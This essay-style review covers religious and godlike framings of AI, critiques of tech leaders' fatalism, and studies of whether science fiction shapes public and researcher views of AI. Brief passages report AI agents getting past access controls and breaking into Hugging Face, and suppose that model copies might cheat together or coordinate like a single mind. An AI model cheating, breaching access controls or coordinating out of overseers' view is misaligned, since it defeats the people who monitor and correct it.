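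*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, answers critics who said that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". It defends an ordinary rule of risk management: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The rule is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it goes too far when people use it to justify spending everything on one danger. In Boing Boing's *AI alarmism* (2016), Cegłowski observes that if trillions of future lives are at stake, it no longer seems rational to work on malaria, war or anything else.

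### The charge of idolatry

Religious critics object that people shouldn't give a machine the trust or devotion they owe to God. This objection doesn't depend on any forecast of AI's power, because a powerful machine could be an idol as easily as a feeble one.

The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church devoted to AI. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he closed it in 2021 and announced its return in 2023, saying that a couple of thousand people had joined. He has argued that a machine able to do everything a god can do is, for all practical purposes, a god. Singler told Farsight that this is like a Turing test for divinity, and that believers would find it ridiculous because nobody can design a God into being.

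Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) shows him greeting Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, at its presentation on 25 May. The pope begins with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city where God and humanity live together. The Good Newsroom's *Pope Leo's AI Encyclical Warns of Temptation to Build Future Excluding God* quotes his description of the "Babel syndrome" as an "idolatry of profit". This warning is about worshipping money, and it applies even if nobody worships AI. Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'* quotes his statement that technology "is never neutral" because it takes on the character of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it.

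The theologian Michael Morelli, whom Singler discusses, compares everyday technology to the altar "to an unknown god" that Saint Paul found in Athens. He thinks people should ask who is behind the altar. Secular critics also ask who is behind AI.

### Company decisions as fate

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O'Sullivan argues that technology leaders present their own choices as destiny by saying that AGI is coming whether anyone likes it or not. "When tech leaders say we can't stop progress," he writes, they mean "you can't stop us." RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, describing AI as "the arrival of an alien intelligence". This description also makes AI seem to arrive by itself, when in fact companies hire people to build it and pay for the computers.

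O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and he soon returned as chief executive. Microsoft had invested billions in the company but had no formal power over the board. A few dozen people with money, votes or scarce skills could each have acted differently, so the outcome was not inevitable.

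O'Sullivan goes too far when he concludes that "it was about profit" and never about saving humanity. The episode shows that commercial pressure won, but some of the people involved may still have believed the warnings. He also says that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it, but Hinton and Yudkowsky don't run AI companies, and they warn about AI to slow or stop it. Both the people building AI and the people trying to stop it can use godlike descriptions. The problem is the added claim that nobody can prevent such a machine, which Vinge made in 1993.

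Competition also makes the choice harder than O'Sullivan suggests, since AI companies are in much the same position as the fish farmers in Alexander's lake. People who call the outcome fate overlook the possibility of a rule that binds all the companies, while people who blame a single company's greed overlook the need for such a rule.

### Labour, power stations and blame

In *Digital intervention*, an introduction to a set of essays on AI and religion in The Immanent Frame, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen argue that religious language helps to hide what AI is made of. People picture data floating in "the cloud" and forget the mines that supply the minerals, the water that cools the machines and the cables under the sea. One of the essays describes workers in Bangladesh whom companies hire to label online videos as "toxic" or "safe". The workers have to watch what the companies don't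 want anyone else to see, and apply rules written by officials in richer countries.

O'Sullivan gives the example of pollution from generating electricity for AI. Elon Musk praised Bostrom's book on superintelligence and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. O'Sullivan writes that Musk's own AI company puts 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde into the air of Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black neighbourhood in Memphis.

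Godlike language probably doesn't hide all of this equally. People who expect superintelligence often talk about chips and electricity, because they think these limit how soon it will arrive. *AI 2027*, for example, includes forecasts of computing power. They tend to leave out the people who breathe the exhaust or label the videos. But manufacturers of clothes and phones also hide their suppliers' working conditions, and they do it without religious language, so removing that language from descriptions of AI wouldn't by itself make anyone pay attention to these people.

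The language has a clearer effect on whom people blame. A Lyft driver who thanks the algorithm for a blessing, or curses it for low earnings, is responding to a dispatch system that Lyft designed and can change. Singler notes that drivers can't see how it works, which may be why it seems to have a will. According to O'Sullivan, handheld devices at Amazon set warehouse workers' routes and monitor their toilet breaks, and the system automatically fires people who fall behind. A manager chose the target and the penalty. Someone who wants to appeal needs to find that manager, and "the algorithm decided" doesn't identify them.

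### Who plays the machine

Cave and Dihal argued in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020) that English-speaking culture mostly imagines intelligent machines as white. They considered humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock pictures, films and television. Even a machine without a face can seem white because of its accent and choice of words. Cave and Dihal suggest that white people treat their own colour as the default and associate it with intelligence, professional work and power. A white robot servant also lets a white audience imagine a life of ease with no people of colour in it, even as servants. The paper mainly interprets images, so it can't show how much they change what viewers think.

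The people who envision these machines are also a narrow group. Thelot names Altman, Musk, Bostrom and Kurzweil as the main visionaries and asks whom their machine would save, since mind uploading would probably go first to those who could pay. Syed Mustafa Ali criticised Geraci's work for overlooking the history and politics of race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson published the criticism and called it vitally important.

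In other traditions, a machine can be connected with the sacred without being cleverer than its makers. Geraci reports that when robots first entered Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate the emperor's accession, and some people prayed to it. In Shinto, even a rock or a river can have *kami*, or spiritual power. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood, but he denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious.

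Apocalyptic ideas about AI also exist outside the West. Singler mentions Hindus who think AI might play the part of Kalki, the last incarnation of Vishnu, who comes to restore the world at the end of a dark age. Geraci admitted in 2010 that scholars had no idea how India's religious traditions might affect robotics there, and that even the evidence on Japan was thin.

### One god or many copies

The word "god", at least for monotheists, suggests a single being with a single will, but companies run an AI model as a very large number of copies. Each copy gets its own instructions, tools and permissions, and has no access to what the others are doing unless someone connects them. The company decides how many to run and when to withdraw them. Some of the people in Singler's study came closer to this than the futurists do when they wrote of "algorithm gods" in the plural. Singler thinks they knew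 that different platforms use different algorithms.

Copies of a model share its faults, so a flaw that leads one copy to cheat will probably lead many to cheat, and switching off one achieves little. Unlike a god, though, the copies run on machines that staff can monitor and shut down. If the copies could coordinate well enough, they might still behave much like a single mind.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, goes further in rejecting the idea of superintelligence as a lone machine. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as collective systems, and that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive. Markets and governments can do things that no individual could, but Weyl is using "superintelligence" in another sense, so his view doesn't settle whether an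 AI will outthink the best humans at nearly everything.

In *Strong and Weak AI Narratives*, Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024) call for public debate to pay more attention to existing systems. They label stories about machines that match or surpass people "strong" and stories about the workings and effects of current AI "weak". The terms describe the machine in the story, not the story's quality. Their advice is sensible, but the boundary between the two categories keeps shifting, and an accurate weak narrative now has to include agents that get past access controls.

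### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics believe that fear of superintelligence crowds out concern for what AI does today. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) writes that this fear has "over-shadowed" the political and economic risks, and some of the scholars interviewed by Chubb and colleagues held the same view. One pointed out that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

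Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophe. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. All participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

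| What participants rated | Effect of reading about catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | Up 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | Up 0.18 in the first; no clear effect in the third |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | No clear effect in the second or third |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | Down 0.42 in the second, just short of significance; no clear effect in the third |

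The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe throughout. Only the drop of 0.42 supports the critics. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment.

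This is good evidence against the simple version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people forget about bias. It is weaker evidence against O'Sullivan's claim, which is about how years of repetition affect institutions. A participant can rate every danger highly, but parliaments have limited time to debate and regulators have limited staff. Officials might spend their money on something else even if voters stay worried about workplace surveillance. In Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

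O'Sullivan says that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its most forceful duties on the developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce for extreme risks. These examples show that governments gave future dangers a good deal of attention, but not that they gave present harms less attention as a result. The executive order also dealt with civil rights and labour, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of risk in one law. To prove distraction, O'Sullivan would need an example such as a bill on monitoring workers that failed because legislators had turned their attention to the risk of extinction, and he doesn't offer one. Business lobbying could explain weak labour protections just as well.

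### What the critics' own language can hide

People who distrust godlike descriptions of AI can come to dismiss whatever AI companies say about their systems. Scott and Klassen, in The Immanent Frame, call AI "a retrospective tool of word and image recombination". O'Sullivan calls research on AGI timelines and alignment "speculative fiction". Neither description would lead a reader to expect AI agents to break into Hugging Face, as they did in July 2026. O'Sullivan does concede that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control that later proved useful.

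The argument from motive also applies in both directions, because calling a product godlike may attract investors, while calling it an ordinary tool may help a company escape regulation. Nobody can tell how capable a system is from who benefits from the description, so critics who want companies to answer for harm need good evidence of what the systems can do.

Some executives reject the religious language themselves. Arthur Mensch complained to the *New York Times* in 2024 that talk of AGI was about "creating God", and said that as an atheist he didn't believe in AGI. His conclusion doesn't follow, because whether a machine can outperform people at most tasks doesn't depend on whether God exists.

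In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk about their mission "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous "to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms" and to see companies as shaping the world on their own. Yet he expects AI to compress decades of medical progress into a few years, and he took his title from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over everyone.

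O'Sullivan would not be satisfied, because he regards Anthropic's promises of caution as "elaborate safety theatre". Amodei's preferred image is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model, each surpassing a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. This describes how companies run AI better than "god" does, and people can check its claim about ability. But it still leaves out the owner, since these geniuses would answer to a company rather than to a government, as a country's citizens do.

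## Whether fiction changes what the public expects

Some people say that films have taught the public to fear AI. Media researchers have two main accounts of how this could happen.

In the 1970s George Gerbner and Larry Gross proposed that people who watch a great deal of television gradually come to see the real world as more like the one on the screen, an effect known as cultivation. They meant television as a whole, but later researchers applied the idea to single genres. Someone who watches science fiction most evenings sees far more murderous computers than other viewers do, and may come to think of AI as dangerous.

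Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. According to Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, who developed the idea in 2000, absorbed readers put up less resistance to what a story implies, because they are too busy following it to argue with it. For example, an audience gripped by HAL's refusal to open the doors isn't asking whether a real computer would want to go on existing.

If cultivation explains the public's views, heavy viewers should differ from light viewers, and a single film should matter little. If transportation explains them, one film might be enough, and it should most affect the people who are most absorbed in it. Under either account, the effect need not be fear. A viewer who grew up with *WALL-E* and *Star Trek*'s Data should come to expect friendly machines.

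Science fiction may also persuade people less than other stories do. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments in which readers picked up true and false information from stories and used it soon afterwards in a general knowledge quiz. They did this less often with fantastic stories, perhaps because a strange world is easier to keep separate from one's own.

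Most of the research on AI predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Of the main studies described here, only a 2024 survey and half of one set of interviews came later.

### Killer robots, film stills and a whole film

In 2013 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using pop culture to scare the public. To find out whether the tactic worked, Young and Carpenter tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers. They also gave everyone a list of hit films and series and asked which they had seen, half before the questions about weapons and half afterwards. They published the results in 2018 and summarise them on the politics site Good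 Authority.

Neither the label nor the reminder of films changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons. Being asked about films first strengthened that opposition, but only among the keenest fans.

Young and Carpenter couldn't assign people to be science fiction fans, so something other than science fiction may explain why fans oppose the weapons. They did control the order of the questions, so the extra opposition among fans who had just been thinking about films probably came from being reminded of them. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of the research, adds that viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. That fits cultivation, but people's existing views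 may also influence what they choose to watch.

When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill. People don't always know where their opinions come from, but someone could have these reasons without having seen a science fiction film.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether pictures from films affect support for AI. In March 2020, 1,936 American adults read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both, and some neither. Within each of these groups, people saw pictures of a smart speaker and the Siri logo, of two friendly robots, or of the Terminator and the villain Ultron from the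 *Avengers* films, or saw no pictures. Everyone rated their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

Support averaged 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read only the frightening one, and 2.50 among those who read neither. The first two groups differed little from each other, and neither differed clearly from the third. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, only in combination with the text. Average support ranged from 2.70 for the hopeful sentence beside the smart speaker to 2.22 for the frightening sentence beside the Terminator and Ultron.

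That gap of almost half a point is between the highest and lowest of sixteen combinations, which differ in both words and pictures, so it doesn't measure the effect of the film images alone. Pintér suggests, on the basis of this experiment, that science fiction films may fundamentally influence whether the public accepts AI. The experiment gives little support for this, since a picture of the Terminator had no clear effect without a sentence about how to interpret it. Participants also saw still pictures while filling in a questionnaire, so they couldn't become absorbed in a story.

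Appel and colleagues used whole films in an experiment in the mid-2010s. Twenty-nine students watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia becomes friends with his robot carer. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Afterwards the students rated how clear an idea they had of robots that help old people, how well such robots fitted their principles, and whether they would use one.

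On a five-point scale, the students who had seen the robot film scored one point higher for clarity straight after it and 0.97 higher about 16 days later. But they were hardly more willing to use a robot. The difference was 0.16 at first and 0.12 at the follow-up, both well within what chance could produce.

The lasting gain in clarity is partly due to the questions. Students rated, for example, whether they could name several chores a robot might do for an old person, which is easy after watching a robot do them for an hour and a half. There were so few students that the film's true immediate effect on willingness could be anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

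Appel and colleagues put more emphasis on an indirect effect of the film. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to find them more compatible with their own principles, and those students were more willing to use one. But the researchers assigned only the film at random, so a student who already liked the idea of robot carers might have scored high on all three measures regardless of the film.

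The experiment also does not support transportation (absorption in a story) as the explanation. Students found the two films almost equally absorbing, and how absorbed they felt made no difference to the results. A sample of 56 is too small to be conclusive, but if absorption were the main cause, some sign of it should have appeared.

*Robot & Frank* is a gentle film, so it can't show how a frightening one affects viewers. Pintér describes one attempt to find out, in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about people and robots, then answered questions. Nearly half thought a takeover by technology was realistic, but they weren't asked beforehand, so they may already have thought so.

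### What surveys find

Surveys can show how common the beliefs in films are, but not what a film does to its audience. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain online. Respondents who had heard of AI read eight statements based on the four pairs of hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction and non-fiction. They said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, how it made them feel, and how likely they thought it was to come true.

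| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising (obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons (dominance) | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Let us live for ever (immortality) | 19% | 21% | 19% |
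| Make us prefer AI to human company (alienation) | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make us more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Thirty percent of people thought an "uprising" likely and 16% thought it unlikely, but the statement they read said only that computers might become more powerful than us. Someone could agree with that while thinking of chess programs or stock markets, without expecting any machine to rebel. The 30% figure shows that many people took powerful computers seriously, but it doesn't measure how many expected a revolt like the one in *The Terminator*.

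Respondents thought the four best-known ideas were the most likely, as cultivation theory would predict. But they could have come across these ideas in the news or in conversation as well as in films. Journalists may also write more about possibilities that already seem likely. Worry followed a different pattern. Half the respondents were concerned that people would come to prefer AI to human company, though only 18% thought this likely and few had heard of it.

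In the same survey, 622 people described AI in their own words. A quarter of them mentioned robots, which fits the Royal Society's complaint that popular stories give intelligent machines human bodies. But only 14 mentioned fiction, and six of those named Spielberg's *A.I.*, perhaps because of its title.

In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked more directly about films, television and games, surveying 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. When respondents chose from a list of things AI can do, about half chose replacing human jobs, 44% chose surveillance, and 19% chose taking over the world. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. They were somewhat more likely to believe that it could replace jobs or watch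 people, but so were those who got their information from the news.

People's beliefs differed more depending on whether they thought entertainment shows AI realistically. Of those who thought it did and had a definite view on the matter, 42% said they could feel affection for an AI, compared with 15% of those who found entertainment unrealistic. Those who found it realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future and less likely to say it could replace jobs.

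The difference on takeovers was much smaller. By Nader and colleagues' counts, 24% of people who found entertainment realistic believed that AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who found it unrealistic. The researchers report a significant relationship, but a five-point gap between groups of 455 and 175 could easily arise by chance. It is also unclear which belief comes first, since someone who already thinks that people will fall in love with machines will naturally find *Her* realistic.

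In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) studied the same 1,936 Americans as the experiment with film pictures, so the two studies aren't wholly independent. They interviewed 1,205 of them again about six months later, in September and October 2020. People who watched more science fiction were neither more nor less supportive of AI in March, and their support changed no differently from other people's by the autumn.

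At the first interview, the researchers also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% named something from science fiction, most often *The Terminator*, and frequent viewers were more likely to do so. But those who named a fictional AI were no more hostile to real AI than anyone else, once the researchers controlled for other differences between people.

Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, keen viewers of science fiction ended up more supportive of AI than people who rarely watched it (2.89 versus 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 4). Among keen viewers, those who often talked about technology with friends and family ended up much less supportive than those who never did (1.77 versus 2.65). Brewer and colleagues had predicted the first result because news at the time was mostly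 favourable, which they thought would strengthen the friendly images from films and weaken the menacing ones. They had not predicted how conversation would affect science fiction viewers, and suggested only after seeing the result that friends may prefer to discuss the frightening films. All the combinations together explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's later opinions.

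Other surveys have found clearer relationships, but in opposite directions. In 2015 Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed 1,541 Americans and found that those who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. Pintér calls the relationship moderate and notes that it remained after Liang and Lee allowed for age and other demographic differences. Someone can fear AI and still want governments to fund it, so this result and Brewer and colleagues' may both be right.

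A February 2024 online survey asked 1,015 American adults about two speculative technologies, mind uploading and terraforming (changing another planet so that people can live there). People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing both. This counts against the idea that grim stories simply create opposition, because many of the best-known stories about uploading are grim. In *Black Mirror*, one character keeps copied minds as prisoners and makes them work as servants. Viewers may remember what the technology could do and discount its misuse by the villain.

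The survey results only partly fit transportation theory. People who felt more absorbed in science fiction were more supportive of terraforming, but not of uploading. Respondents' overall television and film viewing was unrelated to any of their answers, which is evidence against the original form of cultivation theory.

### Influence or taste

None of these surveys can show whether watching science fiction changes people's opinions or whether people with certain opinions like science fiction. Suppose watching it changes no one's opinion, and 300 of 1,000 people love new technology. Of those 300, 60% often watch science fiction, and 80% support AI whether or not they watch it. Of the other 700, 20% often watch it, and 40% support AI whether or not they do. The 320 frequent viewers then include 200 supporters of AI, or 62.5%, while the other 680 people include 320 supporters, or 47%. A survey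 would find frequent viewers 15 points more supportive of AI.

People may also seek out stories about things they already fear, which would produce Liang and Lee's result even if films had no influence. Researchers can compare viewers and non-viewers of the same age, sex and education, but they can't adjust for a love of gadgets or a taste for horror unless they have measured it.

Interviewing people twice lets researchers account for the opinions people already held, but not for every difference in taste. An enthusiast and a sceptic who gave the same answer in March might react differently to the news that summer. Six months is also a short time to look for cultivation, which is supposed to take years.

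Fiction could affect what people expect of AI even if a survey finds no relationship between the two. If *The Terminator* makes some viewers more fearful and *WALL-E* makes others less so, a question about how often people watch science fiction could miss both effects. Comparing viewers with non-viewers also assumes that non-viewers haven't absorbed the stories in some other way. A student in Budapest told interviewers, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If nearly everyone picks up the same images from jokes, news pictures and conversation, the stories could have a large effect on a whole society that couldn't be found by comparing its members.

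### The imagination gap

That student was one of 60 undergraduates whom Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed about AI and robots. They were aged 19 to 23, and none studied science or engineering. Thirty took part between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT, and the other thirty between October 2024 and February 2025. Each interview lasted half an hour to an hour.

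Vicsek and Pinter separated what people can imagine from what they expect. They asked the students to describe a very bad future and a very good one, however unlikely, and at another point asked what they thought would really happen. A survey that measured only how likely people think a takeover is would miss those who can picture one in detail but don't expect it to happen.

Fifty of the sixty students referred to science fiction without prompting. Only 15 said they liked the genre, so at least 35 of those who referred to it were not fans. Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it unprompted. Only two students called it highly realistic, while six called it entirely unrealistic. Students usually thought that films take a real problem and greatly exaggerate it. Those who thought a catastrophe was possible tended to put it 100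 or 200 years away.

Students easily described bad futures, such as wars against robots, dictatorships run by machines, and survivors living in small settlements. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer, such as better healthcare and education, or robots doing the washing-up. Only a few students could cite a hopeful film, and one of the films they cited was *Her*, even though its love story ends unhappily.

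Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. The students' bad futures involved strong AI, with conscious machines and the collapse of civilisation. Their good futures usually involved weak AI, such as a smart home that works a little better than today's. Few of the students could imagine a better organised society.

Vicsek and Pinter blame a shortage of hopeful stories, and good-story bias would help to explain the shortage. But their interviews can't rule out the simpler explanation that ruin may be easier to describe than a good society, whatever people have watched. One war is enough to end civilisation, whereas a good future needs work, schools, courts and hospitals that all function, and people disagree about how to run those. To test this, researchers could have some people read hopeful stories and others read something else, then compare the futures they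 imagine. They could also ask about a technology that has no famous disaster story like *The Terminator*, and see whether people still imagine bad futures more easily.

The gap might matter even if nobody believes the films. Vicsek and Pinter argue, as Javorsky does, that people need to be able to picture a good future before they can work towards it. They recommend "backcasting", in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to find the steps to it. They also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, or feel no urgency about one they think is two centuries away. Their interviews make these consequences plausible but don't test them.

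### After ChatGPT

In the first set of interviews, many students had never used anything they regarded as real AI. Several had tried assistants such as Siri but didn't think these counted. With so little experience, they often relied on science fiction. By the second set, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. In 2021 and 2022, students had often assumed that AI would not make real art in the foreseeable future. Three years later, few still thought so, and some worried that AI was already making it.

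After using AI, some students thought the films looked exaggerated, while others reasoned that if a machine could already hold a conversation, the films might be less far-fetched than they had supposed. Pintér's review describes an earlier study in which people encountered a real robot built to move around a city, and their hopes and fears shifted towards what they saw it do.

The two sets of interviews involved different students, so some of the change may come from who happened to take part. All of them lived in one city and had grown up mostly with Hollywood's science fiction. Still, the shift makes sense, because people with no other information about AI used to rely on films. The shift also limits what we can learn about the present from older surveys, since most of the people who answered questions about AI in early 2020 had never had a real conversation with one.

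### Images more than beliefs

How often people mention fiction depends heavily on what researchers ask them to do.

| Study | Task | Who mentioned fiction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cave and colleagues | Describe AI to a friend | 14 of 622 (2%) |
| Brewer and colleagues | Say what first comes to mind about AI | 203 of 1,936 (11%) |
| Nader and colleagues | Describe AI in one word | 11% named a future technology, often a fictional AI |
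| Vicsek and Pinter | Talk at length and imagine the distant future | 50 of 60 (83%) |

Some of this difference comes from the length of the interviews, since people who talk for an hour have more chances to mention a film. The task also matters, because few people need a film to explain what AI is, but no one can draw on experience to describe a catastrophe that has never happened.

The evidence that fiction creates fear is weak. Neither American experiment found that reminding people of films or showing them a picture from one had a general effect, and the surveys disagree about whether viewers are more fearful, more supportive or much like everyone else. The news-style headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments changed people's views of catastrophe more consistently than any film image did in the experiments described here. Years of viewing could still have a large effect. Pintér found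 few experiments and no long-term studies, and none of the experiments described here measured fear before and after a whole frightening film.

There is better evidence that fiction supplies the images people use to think. Frequent viewers in Brewer and colleagues' survey named more fictional machines but were no more opposed to real ones. *Robot & Frank* gave students a clearer idea of a robot carer but did not make them noticeably keener to have one. The students in Budapest used *The Matrix* to describe a future they didn't expect. In all three cases, people took an image from fiction without the attitude that critics assume comes with it.

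Researchers had seen something similar with other technologies. In 2008 Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger reported on 20 British focus groups about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. People frequently brought up science fiction, but often as a joke, a criticism or a quick way to make a point. Kitzinger later argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, because they don't have to answer the public's worries if those worries come from films. Young and Carpenter's respondents gave reasons for opposing autonomous weapons that deserved an answer whether or not the respondents had seen *The Terminator*.

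An image can still affect how people argue. In 2020 the New York police acquired a robot dog, and Nader and colleagues report that it reminded many residents of "Metalhead", a *Black Mirror* episode in which very similar machines hunt people. City council members made the same comparison when they criticised the police, whose contract for the robot ended in April 2021. New Yorkers might have objected to a police robot anyway, but the episode gave them a short way to explain what they feared it would become.

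## Whether fiction changes what researchers, executives and governments do

Few people who watch *The Terminator* will ever decide what an AI company builds or what a government allows, but a small effect on those few could matter more than a large effect on everyone else. Fiction might draw people into AI research, suggest problems for them to work on, help them explain their work, or change a policy decision.

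Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence. A roboticist who loved Asimov at twelve may sincerely credit him for a career, but many other children who loved Asimov chose different careers. To test whether fiction draws people into AI, researchers would have to follow young readers and similar non-readers and compare how many entered the field. The best evidence that a story led a team to choose a problem is a dated notebook or grant application showing that the story came first and that the team wasn't already moving toward that problem. Showing that researchers use fiction to explain their work takes much less evidence, since a lecture that mentions HAL is already an example. A claim that fiction changed policy needs documents or witnesses linking the story to the decision, and some reason to think that officials would otherwise have decided differently or later.

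### What AI researchers say about their reading

For *What AI researchers read* (2022), Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They found six roles for literature: research focus, career choice, forming a community, communicating science, thinking about ethics, and imagining future societies. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives examples of each.

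One interviewee said that Asimov's robot stories were a key reason they wanted to become an expert in cognitive robotics, like the stories' robot psychologist, Susan Calvin. The examples of fiction influencing what researchers work on are more modest. A researcher in network technology said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) gave the team no research ideas but made them think about a "cooler interface". Another, who works on machines that respond to emotion, said Agatha Christie had given them a better understanding of how people behave.

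Many interviewees described having to deal with films and novels when they explained their work. Some used *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator* or *Robot & Frank* as examples. Others started from the same stories to explain why real AI is different.

Fiction also affects who feels they belong in the field. A major British AI centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read both writers. Dillon worries that shared favourites could keep some people out, particularly if white British and American men wrote most of them.

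On ethics, one researcher used Andrei Tarkovsky's films to think about minds, and another used *Madame Bovary*. On future societies, interviewees mentioned Banks's Culture novels, Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy and, as a model for a world without work, the lives of the Bloomsbury group, a circle of English writers and artists. This shows that novels help some researchers think, but not that novels change what they build.

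Interviews with twenty people in one country can show that these roles exist, but not how common they are. The interviewees were also recalling influences from years earlier, in a conversation about books, and the study had no comparison group of readers who had chosen other work. Dillon says that the six categories need further testing. She also warns that stories of direct influence are rare and often turn out to be wrong. For example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people credit his fiction with the idea. Clarke's fictional space elevator is a better example of influence. It led Marvin Minsky to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory trying to design a pulley that could haul things into space. They failed, and the project had nothing to do with AI, but the fiction did change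 what a leading AI researcher worked on.

Stanway (2022), in *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations*, surveyed astronomers at a national meeting in July 2022 using a poster about exploding stars in science fiction. Passers-by added stickers to show whether they loved the genre and whether it had influenced their "career or life choices". Of 239 stickers, 164 (69%) indicated some influence. But people who stop at a poster about science fiction probably like the genre more than people who walk past. The meeting had 643 in-person attendees, and if the genre had influenced none of those who didn't add a sticker, the share would be 26%.

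An earlier survey that Stanway cites had a very different result. It reached 575 people interested in both science and *Doctor Who*, and at least three-quarters of those who answered said the series had not affected their career or education. Some of Stanway's colleagues at Warwick said their interest in science came first and led them to science fiction.

*Socio Technical Imaginaries of the Future among AI Pioneers* analyses talks and podcast interviews from 2005 to 2025 by people on *Time* magazine's AI lists. Most were optimistic, especially about business, while women and Black or Brown pioneers tended to be more cautious. The analysis doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, so it can't show whether fiction contributed to these views.

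### Science fiction in computing papers
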